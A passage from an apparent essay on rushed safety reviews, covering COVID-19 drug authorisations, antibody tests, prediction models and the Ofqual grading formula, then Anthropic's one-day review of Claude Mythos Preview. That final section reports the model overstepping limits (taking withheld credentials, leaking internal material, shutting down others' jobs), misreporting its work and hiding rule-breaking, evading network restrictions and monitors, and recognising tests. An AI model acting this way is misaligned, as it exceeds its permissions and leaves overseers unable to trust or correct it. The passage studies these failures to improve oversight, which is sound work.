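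The authorisation ended because of trial results rather than these warnings. On 5 June the investigators running RECOVERY, a large British trial that had taken nine days to start, announced that hydroxychloroquine had not reduced deaths. Ten days later the FDA revoked the authorisation, citing new information that included trial results, according to *FDA revokes EUA for hydroxychloroquine, chloroquine* (Mezher, 2020). Nobody could have had those results in March. However, the FDA also reassessed the information it had used in March and judged it differently, according to BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations*. Reviewers could have examined that information more closely before the authorisation if they had taken a week over it.

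It is harder to say how much politics mattered. President Trump had praised the drug as a "game changer", and according to Clyburn's letter, officials pressed the FDA to authorise it. BARDA, which applied for the authorisation, and the FDA, which reviewed it, also answered to the same health secretary. But the best-documented pressure came later. According to RAPS, an association of people who work in regulation, the commissioner told House investigators that from June or July 2020 the White House adviser Peter Navarro wanted the drug authorised for patients outside hospital. The FDA did not give way. The evidence is therefore stronger for this later pressure, which the agency resisted, than for pressure having decided the matter in March. PBS's *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment* points out that many researchers at that time hoped existing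 drugs would work.

Because the FDA decided the same day, these explanations are almost impossible to tell apart. If it had taken five days and published its staff's objections with its answer to each, outsiders could have judged whether it had weighed the evidence or approved the request without doing so. An emergency authorisation can also depend heavily on research done elsewhere. Without RECOVERY and the other trials, the FDA would have had much less reason to reverse its decision in June.

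### Antibody tests that companies sold before review

On 16 March 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection in the blood, without prior review or authorisation. Companies had to check the tests' accuracy themselves, notify the agency, and say on the label that the FDA had not reviewed the test. The agency had faced heavy criticism for delays to tests for current infection, and it considered antibody tests less dangerous because doctors were not supposed to rely on them alone for a diagnosis.

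More than a hundred tests reached the market within weeks. Some sellers falsely claimed that the FDA had approved their product, and laboratories that tried the tests found that accuracy varied widely. On 4 May, 49 days after the policy began, the agency reversed it, requiring manufacturers to apply for authorisation within ten business days and meet minimum accuracy standards.

When few people have had the disease, even a small error rate in these tests can make many of the positive results wrong. Suppose 50 people in every 1,000 have had it, and a test detects 90% of them but wrongly gives a positive result to 5% of everyone else. It will find 45 of the 50 and also flag about 48 of the other 950. More than half of the people who test positive have never been infected, and some of them may stop taking precautions. If the error rate among the uninfected is 1%, fewer than one positive result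 in five is wrong. A company's check on a few dozen samples can't reliably distinguish between these two error rates.

Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's centre for medical devices, and a colleague wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the March policy had been flawed and that the agency should not let such tests onto the market without authorising them. The admission was unusually frank for a regulator, but it came nine months after the policy was reversed, too late to affect anyone's purchase.

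Haste caused this failure more clearly than any of the others. The agency had a working standard, suspended it to save time, and restored it once the results were visible. The mistake came to light quickly, probably because any laboratory could buy a test and try it on blood samples of known status without the manufacturer's permission or documents.

### Many approved trials and few clear answers

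A set of trials can waste most of its patients' participation even when each trial is acceptable by itself. In 2021, two FDA officials, Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock, published an analysis of nearly 2,900 arms (groups of patients who receive the same treatment) in COVID-19 treatment trials around the world. Only about 5% of the arms were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer.

The number of patients a trial needs is easy to underestimate. Suppose 25% of patients die under ordinary care and a very valuable new drug would reduce that to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a trial needs about 1,100 patients in each group, or 2,200 in total. A trial with 100 patients in total has only about a 9% chance of detecting it.

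If 22 hospitals each ran a trial of 100 patients, they would enroll as many people as one adequate trial, but most of the trials would show no clear benefit even if the drug worked. If the drug did nothing, there would still be about a 43% chance (1 − 0.975²²) that at least one trial would appear to show a clear benefit, and that trial would get the attention. Researchers can sometimes get a useful answer by combining the results of small trials, but only if the trials measured the same outcomes and all of them reported.

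The same thing happened with Ebola. *A Systematic Review of Ebola Treatment Trials* (Richardson, Johnston and Draper, 2017) lists 16 studies of treatments during the 2014 to 2016 outbreak. Four tested blood plasma from survivors and four tested the antiviral drug favipiravir. One plasma trial in Sierra Leone enrolled four of a planned 300 patients, and another in Liberia enrolled six of a planned 70. A trial of the antibody treatment ZMapp, which ran in three countries, enrolled 72 of a planned 333. Many of the trials began when the epidemic was already shrinking.

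No single ethics committee could have prevented this. A committee could refuse a plan for 100 patients, but like the Dutch committees, it could not easily see what the others were approving. Britain reduced the problem by keeping a list of approved studies and giving a few large trials national priority. A committee that wants to protect patients from a pointless study should therefore also ask whether those patients could join a larger trial instead.

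Time pressure explains part of the waste. Researchers who had only days to write a plan wrote one for their own hospital, since arranging a joint trial takes longer. But trials too small to answer their question are common in ordinary medicine too. They do more damage in an epidemic, because patients may be available for only a few weeks.

### How the Ebola treatment trials compare

Richardson and colleagues focused mainly on ethics. They assessed the 16 studies against eleven criteria, including committee approval, informed consent and a favourable balance of risks and benefits. Eight studies met all eleven. For the other eight, there was too little information to judge at least one criterion, and two of these also raised definite concerns.

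Fourteen of the 16 had confirmed ethical approval, a much better record than that of the Marseille papers. For one of the other two, the reviewers could find no evidence of approval and no way to contact the researchers. In the second, doctors gave about 100 consecutive Ebola patients in Sierra Leone two cheap drugs, a statin and a blood-pressure medicine, without a written plan, ethical review or the patients' consent to research. They regarded this as compassionate treatment, which means giving an unproven drug to a patient who has no better option. They later reported that only 2% had died, when average mortality in the outbreak was about 40%, but they published no patient records to support the figure. Without a proper study, nobody learned whether the drugs worked, so either about 100 people received useless drugs or other patients probably missed out on a good treatment.

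The second study of concern would have tested amiodarone, a heart drug with serious side effects. Doctors had already given the drug to 65 Ebola patients, and 63% of them died, compared with around 50% of patients who received only supportive care at the same treatment unit. A committee in Sierra Leone approved the trial anyway, but the researchers withdrew it before anyone enrolled.

This is a reassuring record for an outbreak that overwhelmed local health services, but it rests on what researchers said about their own trials. Richardson and colleagues took their information from public registries, published papers and emails with the investigators. Their review shows that most Ebola researchers obtained approval, but not whether they all did what the committees had approved. The proxalutamide trial would have passed several of the same criteria in February 2021, since it had a genuine approval,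 a consent form and a monitoring committee.

### Which failures an extra month would have prevented

We can judge how much haste contributed to these failures by imagining that the original reviewers had another month. That would have been enough time for the FDA to check the accuracy of antibody tests before companies sold any. With hydroxychloroquine, reviewers could have examined the weak evidence more closely and perhaps refused it, though political pressure doesn't go away with more time and may even grow. An extra month would have helped the small COVID-19 trials only if someone had used it to bring the researchers together.

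A month would have made no difference in Marseille or Brazil, because in both cases the researchers departed from what the reviewers had approved. Brazil's commission was responsible, as Cerqueira notes, for directly or indirectly monitoring the studies it approved, but it stepped in only after the researcher asked to expand the trial. Ordinary ethics committees seldom inspect studies either. They rely on researchers' reports, which are usually honest.

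The outbreak only partly explains why doctors gave the statin to Ebola patients without review. It made them want to act at once, but they skipped review because they believed that treating 100 people in a row was not research, and they might have believed that without an outbreak.

| Case | Main cause | Would an extra month of review have helped? | Who found the problem | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
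| Marseille approval 09-022 | Studies went beyond the approval, and the institute's committee was not independent | No | Outside scientists and journalists | Almost 12 years |
| Proxalutamide trial | Trial differed from the approved plan, and nobody checked it in time | No | The ethics commission, from the researcher's own request; journalists and prosecutors | 106 days to suspension |
| Hydroxychloroquine authorisation | Weak evidence and probably political pressure | Perhaps | An FDA official soon after the decision; then trial investigators | 79 days to revocation |
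| Antibody tests | No review before sale | Yes | Outside laboratories and the FDA | 49 days to reversal |
| Small, duplicated COVID-19 trials | No overview across committees | Only with coordination | FDA officials who counted the trials | About a year |

The delays depended much more on who could get the evidence than on how serious each problem was. Laboratories could buy the antibody tests, so they found the bad ones within weeks. The proof against the Marseille papers was in a document that the institute kept private, and outsiders needed a legal procedure to see it. If the institute had been required to publish each approval alongside the papers that cited it, a reader could have noticed in 2010 that a permit to culture stored stool samples did not cover vaginal swabs.

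The table includes only failures that somebody exposed, so it probably exaggerates the role of outsiders. If a monitor corrects a dosing error early in a trial, journalists don't hear of it. Other failures may never have been found. But in the two cases where researchers departed from their approval, the people best placed to notice were patients, hospital staff, import officials and readers of the published papers. The import officials had the ethics approvals on file and still let in more tablets than the studies needed. The others had probably never seen what the reviewers had approved.

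An AI developer could easily avoid that problem by publishing a one-page statement whenever reviewers approve a system for a crisis. The statement would list which checkpoint they tested, who may use it, for what purpose, at how many sites and until when. If a system approved for one hospital spread to twelve, a nurse in the twelfth could see that the approval didn't cover hers. The statement should also name someone outside the developer to whom people can report problems, because in the hydroxychloroquine case somebody inside the agency raised the alarm early, but it took trials run by others to get the decision changed.

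## AI and algorithmic tools rushed into use during COVID-19

Software developers also hurried during COVID-19, and some of their tools reached doctors before anyone outside the team had checked them. A few teams put risk calculators online while journals were still reviewing the papers that described them.

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) published the fullest count of these tools in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a review they updated until 2022. The final version covers 731 models or tests of models from the first year of the pandemic. It concentrates on the 606 that predict who will catch the disease or how ill a patient will become, because laboratory tests had by then made models for diagnosis less necessary. Wynants and colleagues rated 545 of the 606 (90%) at high risk of bias and only 29 at low risk. A high risk of bias means that flaws in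 the data or analysis probably made the model look better than it was.

| Common fault | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|
| Too few patients | 67% |
| Incomplete or unsuitable measures of performance | 56% |
| Poor handling of missing data | 48% |
| No proper allowance for overfitting | 41% |

Overfitting happens when a model picks up coincidences in its training data that don't hold for other patients. Small samples make it a particular danger, and half of the models were built with data from 414 patients or fewer. In an extreme example from early 2020, a model used two blood measurements to predict which children would become severely ill. It had a perfect score, but the data covered only 105 children, eight of them severely ill, and the researchers had tested the model on the same children they used to build it.

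Some of these faults were not caused by a shortage of patients or time. A quarter of the models had adequate data and a sound design, and were flawed only in their statistical analysis. A good statistician might have fixed many of them in a few days.

Wynants and colleagues first searched for papers on 13 March 2020, and the *BMJ* accepted the first version of their review 18 days later. By the first update, which covered papers up to 7 April, they had assessed 66 models, rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias, and advised doctors not to use any of them. They did this mostly by reading the papers. A review of this kind can show within days that nobody has good evidence that a model works, though it can't prove that the model fails.

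The final version of the review picks out eight models that turned out well, including four British ones, called QCovid, that estimate the general population's risk of hospital admission or death. But when researchers tried QCovid on new data, it underestimated the danger for high-risk people, and they had to adjust it. A later review, *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation*, recommended only one score for use with patients, the 4C Mortality Score.

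### A model that recognised the source of an X-ray

Models that diagnose COVID-19 from chest images did no better. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, looked for every such model described between January and early October 2020. In the final version of their review, they read 320 papers in full and excluded 258, mostly because the papers gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce the work. They found none of the models in the remaining 62 papers fit for clinical use. Forty-eight of those papers tested the model only on images from the same source as its training data. Of the 13 that claimed to test on images from an outside source, one used images the model had already trained on.

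In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical model to find out why it is so misleading to test a model on data from the same source as its training data.

To train a model, developers need X-rays of people with and without the disease. Few hospitals could share COVID-19 images in early 2020, so many teams took theirs from an online collection that volunteers had gathered from journal articles and websites, and took X-rays of people without COVID-19 from an older archive. DeGrave and colleagues did the same, using 408 COVID-19 X-rays from the online collection and about 112,000 X-rays of people without the disease from a single American hospital.

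As a result, any consistent difference between the two collections also separated sick people from healthy ones. For instance, radiographers mark the left or right side of each X-ray with a small letter, and the letter's style differed between the collections. Patients' shoulders also tended to sit higher in the COVID-19 images. A model learns to use whatever separates the two groups in its training data, and a letter is much easier to detect than a faint shadow on a lung.

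The developers would then test the model on X-rays they had held back from the same two collections, so the model could still get the answer from the letters, and it scored very well. When DeGrave and colleagues tried their model on X-rays from Spanish hospitals, it lost half its predictive performance.

They confirmed the cause by swapping the letters between a COVID-19 patient's X-ray and a healthy patient's. The model's estimated odds that the healthy patient had COVID-19 rose about a millionfold. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

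Other models learned different shortcuts. Sixteen of the 62 papers used X-rays of children aged one to five as their examples without COVID-19, so a model could do well by distinguishing children from adults. MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) reports that Driggs's own group trained a model that linked lying down with serious illness, because the sickest patients were scanned in that position. Developers can correct such errors once they notice them, but many of the AI researchers lacked the medical knowledge to do so, and many of the doctors lacked the mathematical skills to compensate.

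### The Epic Deterioration Index

Most of the models in these reviews were research projects, but hospitals were already using the Epic Deterioration Index when the pandemic began. Epic, an American company, makes software that stores many hospitals' patient records, and its index uses those records to estimate each patient's risk of getting worse. At least 100 American hospital systems have used the index, which produces a new score every 15 minutes, according to *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*. In spring 2020 many hospitals began relying on it for COVID-19 patients, although Epic had developed it on patients with other illnesses and nobody had published an independent test of it on COVID-19 patients.

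Later studies mostly report a ranking score, the chance that the index rates a random patient who gets worse above a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect index 1. In a 2021 study of COVID-19 patients, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan found a score of 0.79. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, by the makers of a rival model, found that the index scored 0.80 across 607 COVID-19 hospital stays, but only 0.74 for the most useful warnings, those given a day or more ahead. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled seven studies of all kinds of patients, covering about 543,000 hospital stays, and also found 0.79, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80.

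So the index worked about as well on COVID-19 as on older diseases, and roughly as well as the company claimed. By this measure, the risk the hospitals had taken with their patients turned out well.

But a hospital can't use a ranking score alone to decide how to respond to an alarm. At the threshold Singh and colleagues examined, 74% of the COVID-19 patients the index flagged got worse, but it flagged only 39% of all the patients who got worse. A doctor could reasonably watch flagged patients more closely. Watching the others less closely would have been dangerous, because they included about six in ten of the patients who got worse.

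Alarms were also less often right on other wards. In one study of general patients, which used a lower threshold, only 6% of alarms were right. The lower threshold explains part of the gap, but COVID-19 patients were also far more likely to deteriorate. In the rival team's data, they deteriorated in 20.6% of stays, compared with 4.2% for other patients. A hospital that chose its threshold on a COVID-19 ward and then used it everywhere would have had many more false alarms.

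Hospitals had been using the Deterioration Index on COVID-19 patients for three years when Byrd, Southwell and colleagues published *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (2023). They examined more than five million scores for 13,737 patients. The index performed acceptably when they judged each score separately, but poorly when they judged each hospital stay as a whole. It also performed worse for some groups, including American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

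### AI devices with emergency authorisation

A few machine-learning products did go through a regulator, and the FDA gave some of them emergency authorisation.

The best-known example is the COVID Plus Monitor, an armband made by Tiger Tech that the FDA authorised in March 2021. It screens people without symptoms by using light sensors to check for signs of abnormal blood clotting, which can accompany COVID-19. In the company's hospital study of 467 people, the armband flagged 68 of the 69 infected people (98.6%) and correctly cleared 94.5% of the others. The company ran a second study in a school to confirm the result.

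Those are good results from a small study, but about 15% of the people in it were infected. In a school where one person in 100 is infected, about 85% of the alarms would be false at the same error rates. To deal with this, the FDA authorised the armband only for screening, after a temperature check, and not for diagnosis. The restriction matters as much as the accuracy, because a false alarm that leads to a proper test delays someone by an hour or a day, while a false diagnosis could keep them at home for two weeks.

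Some authorised software later met the ordinary standard. ClewICU, which predicts which intensive-care patients will soon need help with breathing or blood pressure, received emergency authorisation in 2020 and ordinary FDA clearance in early 2021. Its developer had to show regulators more than the developers of most models in the *BMJ* review ever showed anyone. Regulators didn't require a large randomised trial, so their decisions don't prove that the software saved lives. But they did require companies to specify who would use it and for what, which many of the published papers never did.

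### The formula that set English school grades

The tool that most visibly affected the most people was a non-medical statistical formula, with rules that officials had written and could explain. Although it did not use machine learning, this section includes it because it was reviewed hurriedly and its faults came to light within hours of its use.

In March 2020, England cancelled that summer's school exams. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to grade and rank their pupils in each subject. Teachers' grades tend to be generous, and the government wanted results to stay in line with earlier years. For larger classes, Ofqual's formula therefore ignored the teachers' grades and kept only their rankings. It took the grades the school's pupils had achieved in that subject over the previous few years, adjusted them for how well the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned them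 in rank order.

If a school enters 25 pupils for maths and usually gets one top grade, the formula may still award only one in a year with two outstanding pupils, and the second pupil can do nothing about it. Pupils in very small classes kept the grades their teachers gave them, because the statistics were too unreliable for so few pupils. Private schools have more small classes, so they gained more. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

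Before using its grading formula, Ofqual held a public consultation, compared several versions, looked for bias against particular groups, and tried to reproduce the 2019 results. In many subjects, roughly four in ten of the reproduced grades were wrong, mostly by one grade. Even this test was easier than the real task, because teachers had not ranked their pupils in 2019 and Ofqual used the pupils' actual exam rankings instead.

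Ofqual had plenty of warnings. The Royal Statistical Society offered two independent experts in the spring, but would not accept the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted them to sign. In July a parliamentary committee asked Ofqual to publish the formula immediately so that others could examine it. Scotland used a similar method and abandoned it after a week of protests, two days before the English results came out.

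Ofqual published the full details of its grading formula only on results day, 13 August. The formula had lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers submitted. Pupils could object without understanding the statistics because they knew what grades their teachers had predicted for their university applications. After street protests, the government and Ofqual agreed on 17 August to let each pupil keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's grade. By then universities had given away many places, so the reversal did not fully undo the damage.

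Haste alone doesn't easily explain this, because Ofqual had almost five months. It had found much of the inaccuracy in its own tests, but went ahead because it thought the alternatives were worse. Another test would have helped only if somebody had been willing to act on the results. Showing head teachers their school's results a week early might have done more, since they would have spotted the absurd cases at once and Ofqual could have corrected them before any pupil lost a university place.

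### What a quick test on local data can find

A hospital could have learned a lot about the medical tools in a few days. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) describes testing in three steps. The developer tests the system on data held back from training, then on data from different patients, and finally on new cases as they arrive in several hospitals. The last step can take months, but a hospital can do the second with its own records before using a tool.

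Suppose a developer reports a ranking score of 0.95 for its X-ray model. A hospital tests the model on 200 of its own recent X-rays, 50 of them from patients with a positive laboratory test. If the model's true score at this hospital is 0.70, the result will fall between about 0.61 and 0.79 in 95 tests out of 100. Any score in that range is far enough below 0.95 to expose the problem, and this kind of test would have caught the model that depended on the letters. The work might take an afternoon once staff have collected the images.

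A local test can also show whether predicted risks match what happens. If a model predicts 20 deaths among 200 patients and 40 die, its estimates are too low, even if it ranks the patients perfectly by risk. The hospital can often correct this without building a new model, as researchers did with QCovid. But the test needs patients whose outcomes the hospital knows, and there may be hardly any in the first weeks of an outbreak.

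Shortcuts are harder to catch when they also work at the hospital testing the model. Most hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, so a model that responds to posture may pass tests at one hospital after another and still miss the disease in someone who walks in with early symptoms. DeGrave and colleagues found that the link with patients' positions carried over to the Spanish X-rays. They concluded that only a minority of their model's performance came from real signs of disease, and that testing on outside data may not be enough.

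A reviewer can add a test that a sound model ought to fail. Roberts and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers blacked out the lungs in each X-ray. A model could still identify which collection an image came from, with a ranking score of at least 0.92, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with a score of 0.68. No doctor could diagnose COVID-19 from those images, so the model must have been using something other than the lungs. Reviewers can check the training data in a similar way. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast alone were enough to predict the diagnosis in a popular public collection of X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

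Two hundred patients are also too few to show whether a tool works poorly for a small group. If 5% of them belong to a minority, the hospital has ten such patients, of whom perhaps two or three have the disease. Byrd and colleagues had thousands of patients. A good result doesn't last indefinitely either, because new variants, vaccines and treatments change patients' risks. The test also can't show whether doctors make better decisions with the tool than without it.

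A local test should be a core check. It takes days at most, and a hospital can't undo the harm if it relies on a bad tool and sends a seriously ill patient home.

### Did the bad models hurt many people?

These tools may not have endangered patients, because hospitals ignored most of them. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use of the faulty X-ray models was probably "rare or nonexistent". Doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test, and hospitals worried about liability if they relied on untested software. On this view, the 90% figure reflects many weak papers rather than a danger to patients, and hospitals' ordinary caution served as a safety review.

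This is probably right about most of the imaging models, but nobody has the records to prove it. Several hospitals installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research. Wynants told MIT Technology Review that some hospitals had signed confidentiality agreements with their AI vendors, and that doctors sometimes said they weren't allowed to name the software they used. She feared that some tools had harmed patients. About two-fifths of the new models that predicted the course of the disease came in a form doctors could use immediately, such as a web calculator.

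The number of bad models is a poor measure of harm because one widely used tool can affect more people than 500 models in unread papers. The Epic index and the grading formula spread because large organisations already had the means to apply them to everyone. Reviewers with little time should therefore start with the tools that will reach the most people, even if those tools look less experimental.

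Even the models that were never used wasted researchers' effort. Hundreds of teams built similar models from similar data and repeated each other's mistakes, much as hospitals ran small trials that couldn't answer their questions. Wynants thought doctors might have had a useful model by the summer of 2021 if these teams had tested existing models instead.

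## What a one-day review of a frontier model found and missed

A hospital can catch a bad X-ray model by testing it on 200 of its own images, because a bad model gets many of them wrong. A frontier model can do thousands of tasks well and then do something harmful in the next one, so a hurried reviewer may never see the failure. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes such a case. The company tested the model for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely, approved it, and later saw it do things the tests had not revealed.

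### How Anthropic used the 24 hours

No outside emergency forced this timetable. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff could use a new checkpoint as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready, including in agentic coding tools, where a model runs commands on the company's computers with little supervision. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic worried it could damage the company's own systems, and for the first time the company held a model back for a separate review. The medical committees had cut their reviews from months to days, whereas Anthropic added a one-day review where there had been no such review.

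During that day, only a small testing group had access to the model. Specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend), interpretability (what happens inside it) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Working in parallel matters on this timetable because twelve ten-hour assessments would take five days if run one after another.

In one assessment, an automated auditor put the model through many invented scenarios and looked for bad behaviour. The team also ran a variant that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. They replayed a week of real requests from the company's own coding work and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. They also checked whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could reason without writing any of it down. Security specialists tried to get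 it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team put its findings into a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block on the model's general internal use. The review could therefore have prevented that use, but the decision lay entirely with people who worked for the company that wanted to use the model.

### What the review found, and what came later

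The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own and recommended going ahead. Even under pressure, the model would not help steal the weights or the keys. In one test, it received malicious instructions and told the user about them instead of following them.

Some results were less comforting. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task undetected by a monitoring system. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, leaving less for a monitor to read. It sometimes misreported its work, for example by reporting steps it had not carried out or submitting proofs it knew were wrong.

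Anthropic opened the model to its staff on 24 February. By the time it published the system card six weeks later, it had seen a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions. In several cases, an early version obtained credentials that the company had deliberately withheld. In another case, an early version posted internal technical material on a public website, against the wishes of the employee it was working for. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it shut down everyone's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. In rare cases, an early version broke a rule and then tried to hide it.

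Anthropic says that the 24-hour review did not catch the most concerning of these behaviours, which emerged only in monitored internal use. When it first let staff use the early versions, it did not know how much risk they posed. It thinks the risk turned out to be manageable, but writes that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day as the card, also describes errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic judges that these errors were not dangerous in a model this capable, but that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

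The review seems to have concentrated on a different danger from the one that occurred. The security specialists had tested whether the model would steal secrets, but the trouble mostly came when staff gave it ordinary work and something got in its way. After investigating, the company was fairly confident that the model had no hidden goal and had been trying to finish its assigned tasks, by means nobody wanted.

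The review did arguably find mild versions of the later problems. Inventing steps in a proof is already a way of misreporting work, and a model that is good at hidden side tasks could also be good at hiding that it had broken a rule. So the reviewers had some idea of the kind of fault to expect, but not of how much damage it could do once the model had permissions on real computers. Findings like these are a reason to begin with fewer permissions, even if they don't justify keeping the model out of use.

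### Anthropic's explanation

The company concluded that it had not tested the model hard enough on long autonomous tasks, the ones that worried it most. It gave three reasons. First, very long working sessions are hard to simulate with the automated auditor, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that reviewers need a large number of sessions to see them. Second, restricting access to a few people during the test limited the variety of work the model was given. Third, the 24-hour limit encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures.

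Only the last of these is purely a matter of time. In ten days, the same small group with the same auditor would have run more tests, but the tests would still have been unlike a long day's work in the company's real systems. The conflict over access is particularly awkward because keeping the model away from most staff for safety during the review also keeps it away from the situations in which it would fail.

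Anthropic later decided that it should have rehearsed the tests on an even earlier checkpoint to find technical problems. A rehearsal takes little effort and would matter most in a short review. If a test breaks and takes six hours to repair, a one-day review loses a quarter of its time.

Some warning signs had also appeared during training. An automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts, sampled across much of the training process, found that the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2%, it increased its own access in some way. Anthropic says its monitoring had raised some concern before internal use began, but that it was unclear whether the behaviour would carry over to real work. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have answered that question, but a few dozen realistic tasks in which the model lacked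 a permission it needed might have.

### How many tests it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of tasks. It gets through one test without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that reviewers see at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For this chance to be 95%, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must equal 0.05, which means that *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and when *p* is small the denominator is about −*p*. So reviewers need about 3/*p* tests, the rule used earlier for the agent that managed a hospital's drug stocks. They need about 30,000 tests for a failure rate of one in 10,000, and about 1.5 million for a rate of two in a million.

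The system card gives rates for several kinds of behaviour. The table adds how likely 10,000 tests would be to show each of them.

| Behaviour of Mythos Preview or its early versions | Rate in the card | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 10,000 tests show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing its own access during training | about 0.2% of episodes | 1,500 | almost 100% |
| Trying to get round network restrictions during training | about 0.05% of episodes | 6,000 | 99% |
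| Trying to get round restrictions in internal use | under 0.01% of responses | over 30,000 | under 63% |
| Breaking a rule and trying to hide it | under 0.001% of interactions | over 300,000 | under 10% |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour in internal use | under 0.0002% of responses | over 1.5 million | under 2% |

The figures for internal use are upper bounds, so reviewers would need even more tests if the behaviour was rarer than that. But the bounds apply only to what the company's automated monitoring detected. The monitoring may have missed some failures, and METR has since questioned how strong it is.

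The numbers make it much less surprising that internal use revealed more than the review did. Suppose a company's staff get a million responses a day from a model (an invented figure). If two in a million were failures, staff would see about 28 in two weeks, while a review with 10,000 tests would find an average of 0.02. Anthropic's outside partners, who tried the model on a small scale, reported no serious incidents. With so little use, that would be expected whether or not the model had these faults.

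To run 1.5 million separate half-hour tests in a day, reviewers would have to run about 31,000 at once. They could use fewer, longer sessions, because the card gives most of these rates per response and one working session can contain hundreds of responses. At 500 responses each, 3,000 sessions would be enough. But the sessions would have to resemble real work, which the auditor struggled to achieve, and if each took twelve hours, only two could run back to back in a day.

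A better way to save time is to test the situations where failures are common. According to the card, the model most often tried to get round restrictions when it lacked access it needed or when a fault stopped it working. Suppose one response in 100 involves a block of this kind, and all the attempts occur in those responses. An overall rate of one in 10,000 then becomes one in 100 among the blocked tasks, so 300 tests are enough instead of 30,000. A team could run 300 tests in an afternoon. It is hard to know which situations to choose, and Anthropic learned much of that by using the model, but the next company to hold a hurried review can start from Anthropic's list.

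### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Running 100 scenarios 100 times each does not produce 10,000 independent tests if the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario. Suppose one scenario in 1,000 reliably provokes a failure. A set of 10,000 different scenarios would almost certainly include at least one of these, but a set of 100 has only about a 10% chance, however often reviewers repeat it.

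Replaying real requests, as Anthropic did, gives more variety. But once the new model does something the old one didn't, the recording can't show how the company's systems would have responded, so somebody has to simulate the rest. The dangerous moments in a long task may come well after that point.

Reviewers also have to recognise failures, and if they notice only half, they need twice as many tests. Anthropic found that the model's competence made its misreporting harder to spot, though still detectable. In a large test, reviewers need software to search the transcripts. If the software wrongly flags one transcript in 1,000, then 1.5 million tests produce 1,500 false alarms and about three real failures. Somebody who can read 20 long transcripts a day would need 75 days to check the false alarms. A hurried reviewer would be tempted to raise the threshold for an alarm, and might then miss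 the real failures.

### What test awareness does to the results

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, the company's interpretability tools showed signs that Mythos Preview was privately considering whether it was being tested. The tools could detect this even when the model did not mention it in its answer or written reasoning.

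If the model never fails when it suspects a test, and is equally likely to suspect dangerous tests and harmless ones, only 71% of the tests can reveal a failure. Reviewers would then need about 42,000 tests instead of 30,000, which is inconvenient but manageable. A more serious problem is that the model may suspect some kinds of test more than others. An invented scenario about stealing weights probably looks more like a test than a request to tidy up code does. If the model recognises every test for a particular failure and behaves well in all of them, running more of those tests will never reveal that failure.

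Anthropic considers 29% low enough, together with its other evidence, to give it a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases. Some of that evidence comes from trying to suppress the signs of awareness and testing the model again. If the model then behaves worse, the ordinary tests made it look better than it is, while unchanged behaviour is somewhat reassuring, provided the suppression worked.

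Test awareness seems to have increased in later models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed it in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 29%, because they come from a different method. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. The percentages are the share of transcripts that score 6 or more, which means that recognizing the test apparently affected something the model chose to do.

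The percentage matters less than how much awareness changes behaviour. If a model behaved identically whether or not it believed it was in a test, even 100% awareness wouldn't make the review less reliable. cheema objects that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of whether awareness makes behaviour better or worse, or by how much. That objection seems right, especially since this scoring method looks for cases where awareness affected a choice. Readers who know how often this happened but not what changed can't tell how far to discount the good results.

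### Whether Anthropic repeated the review

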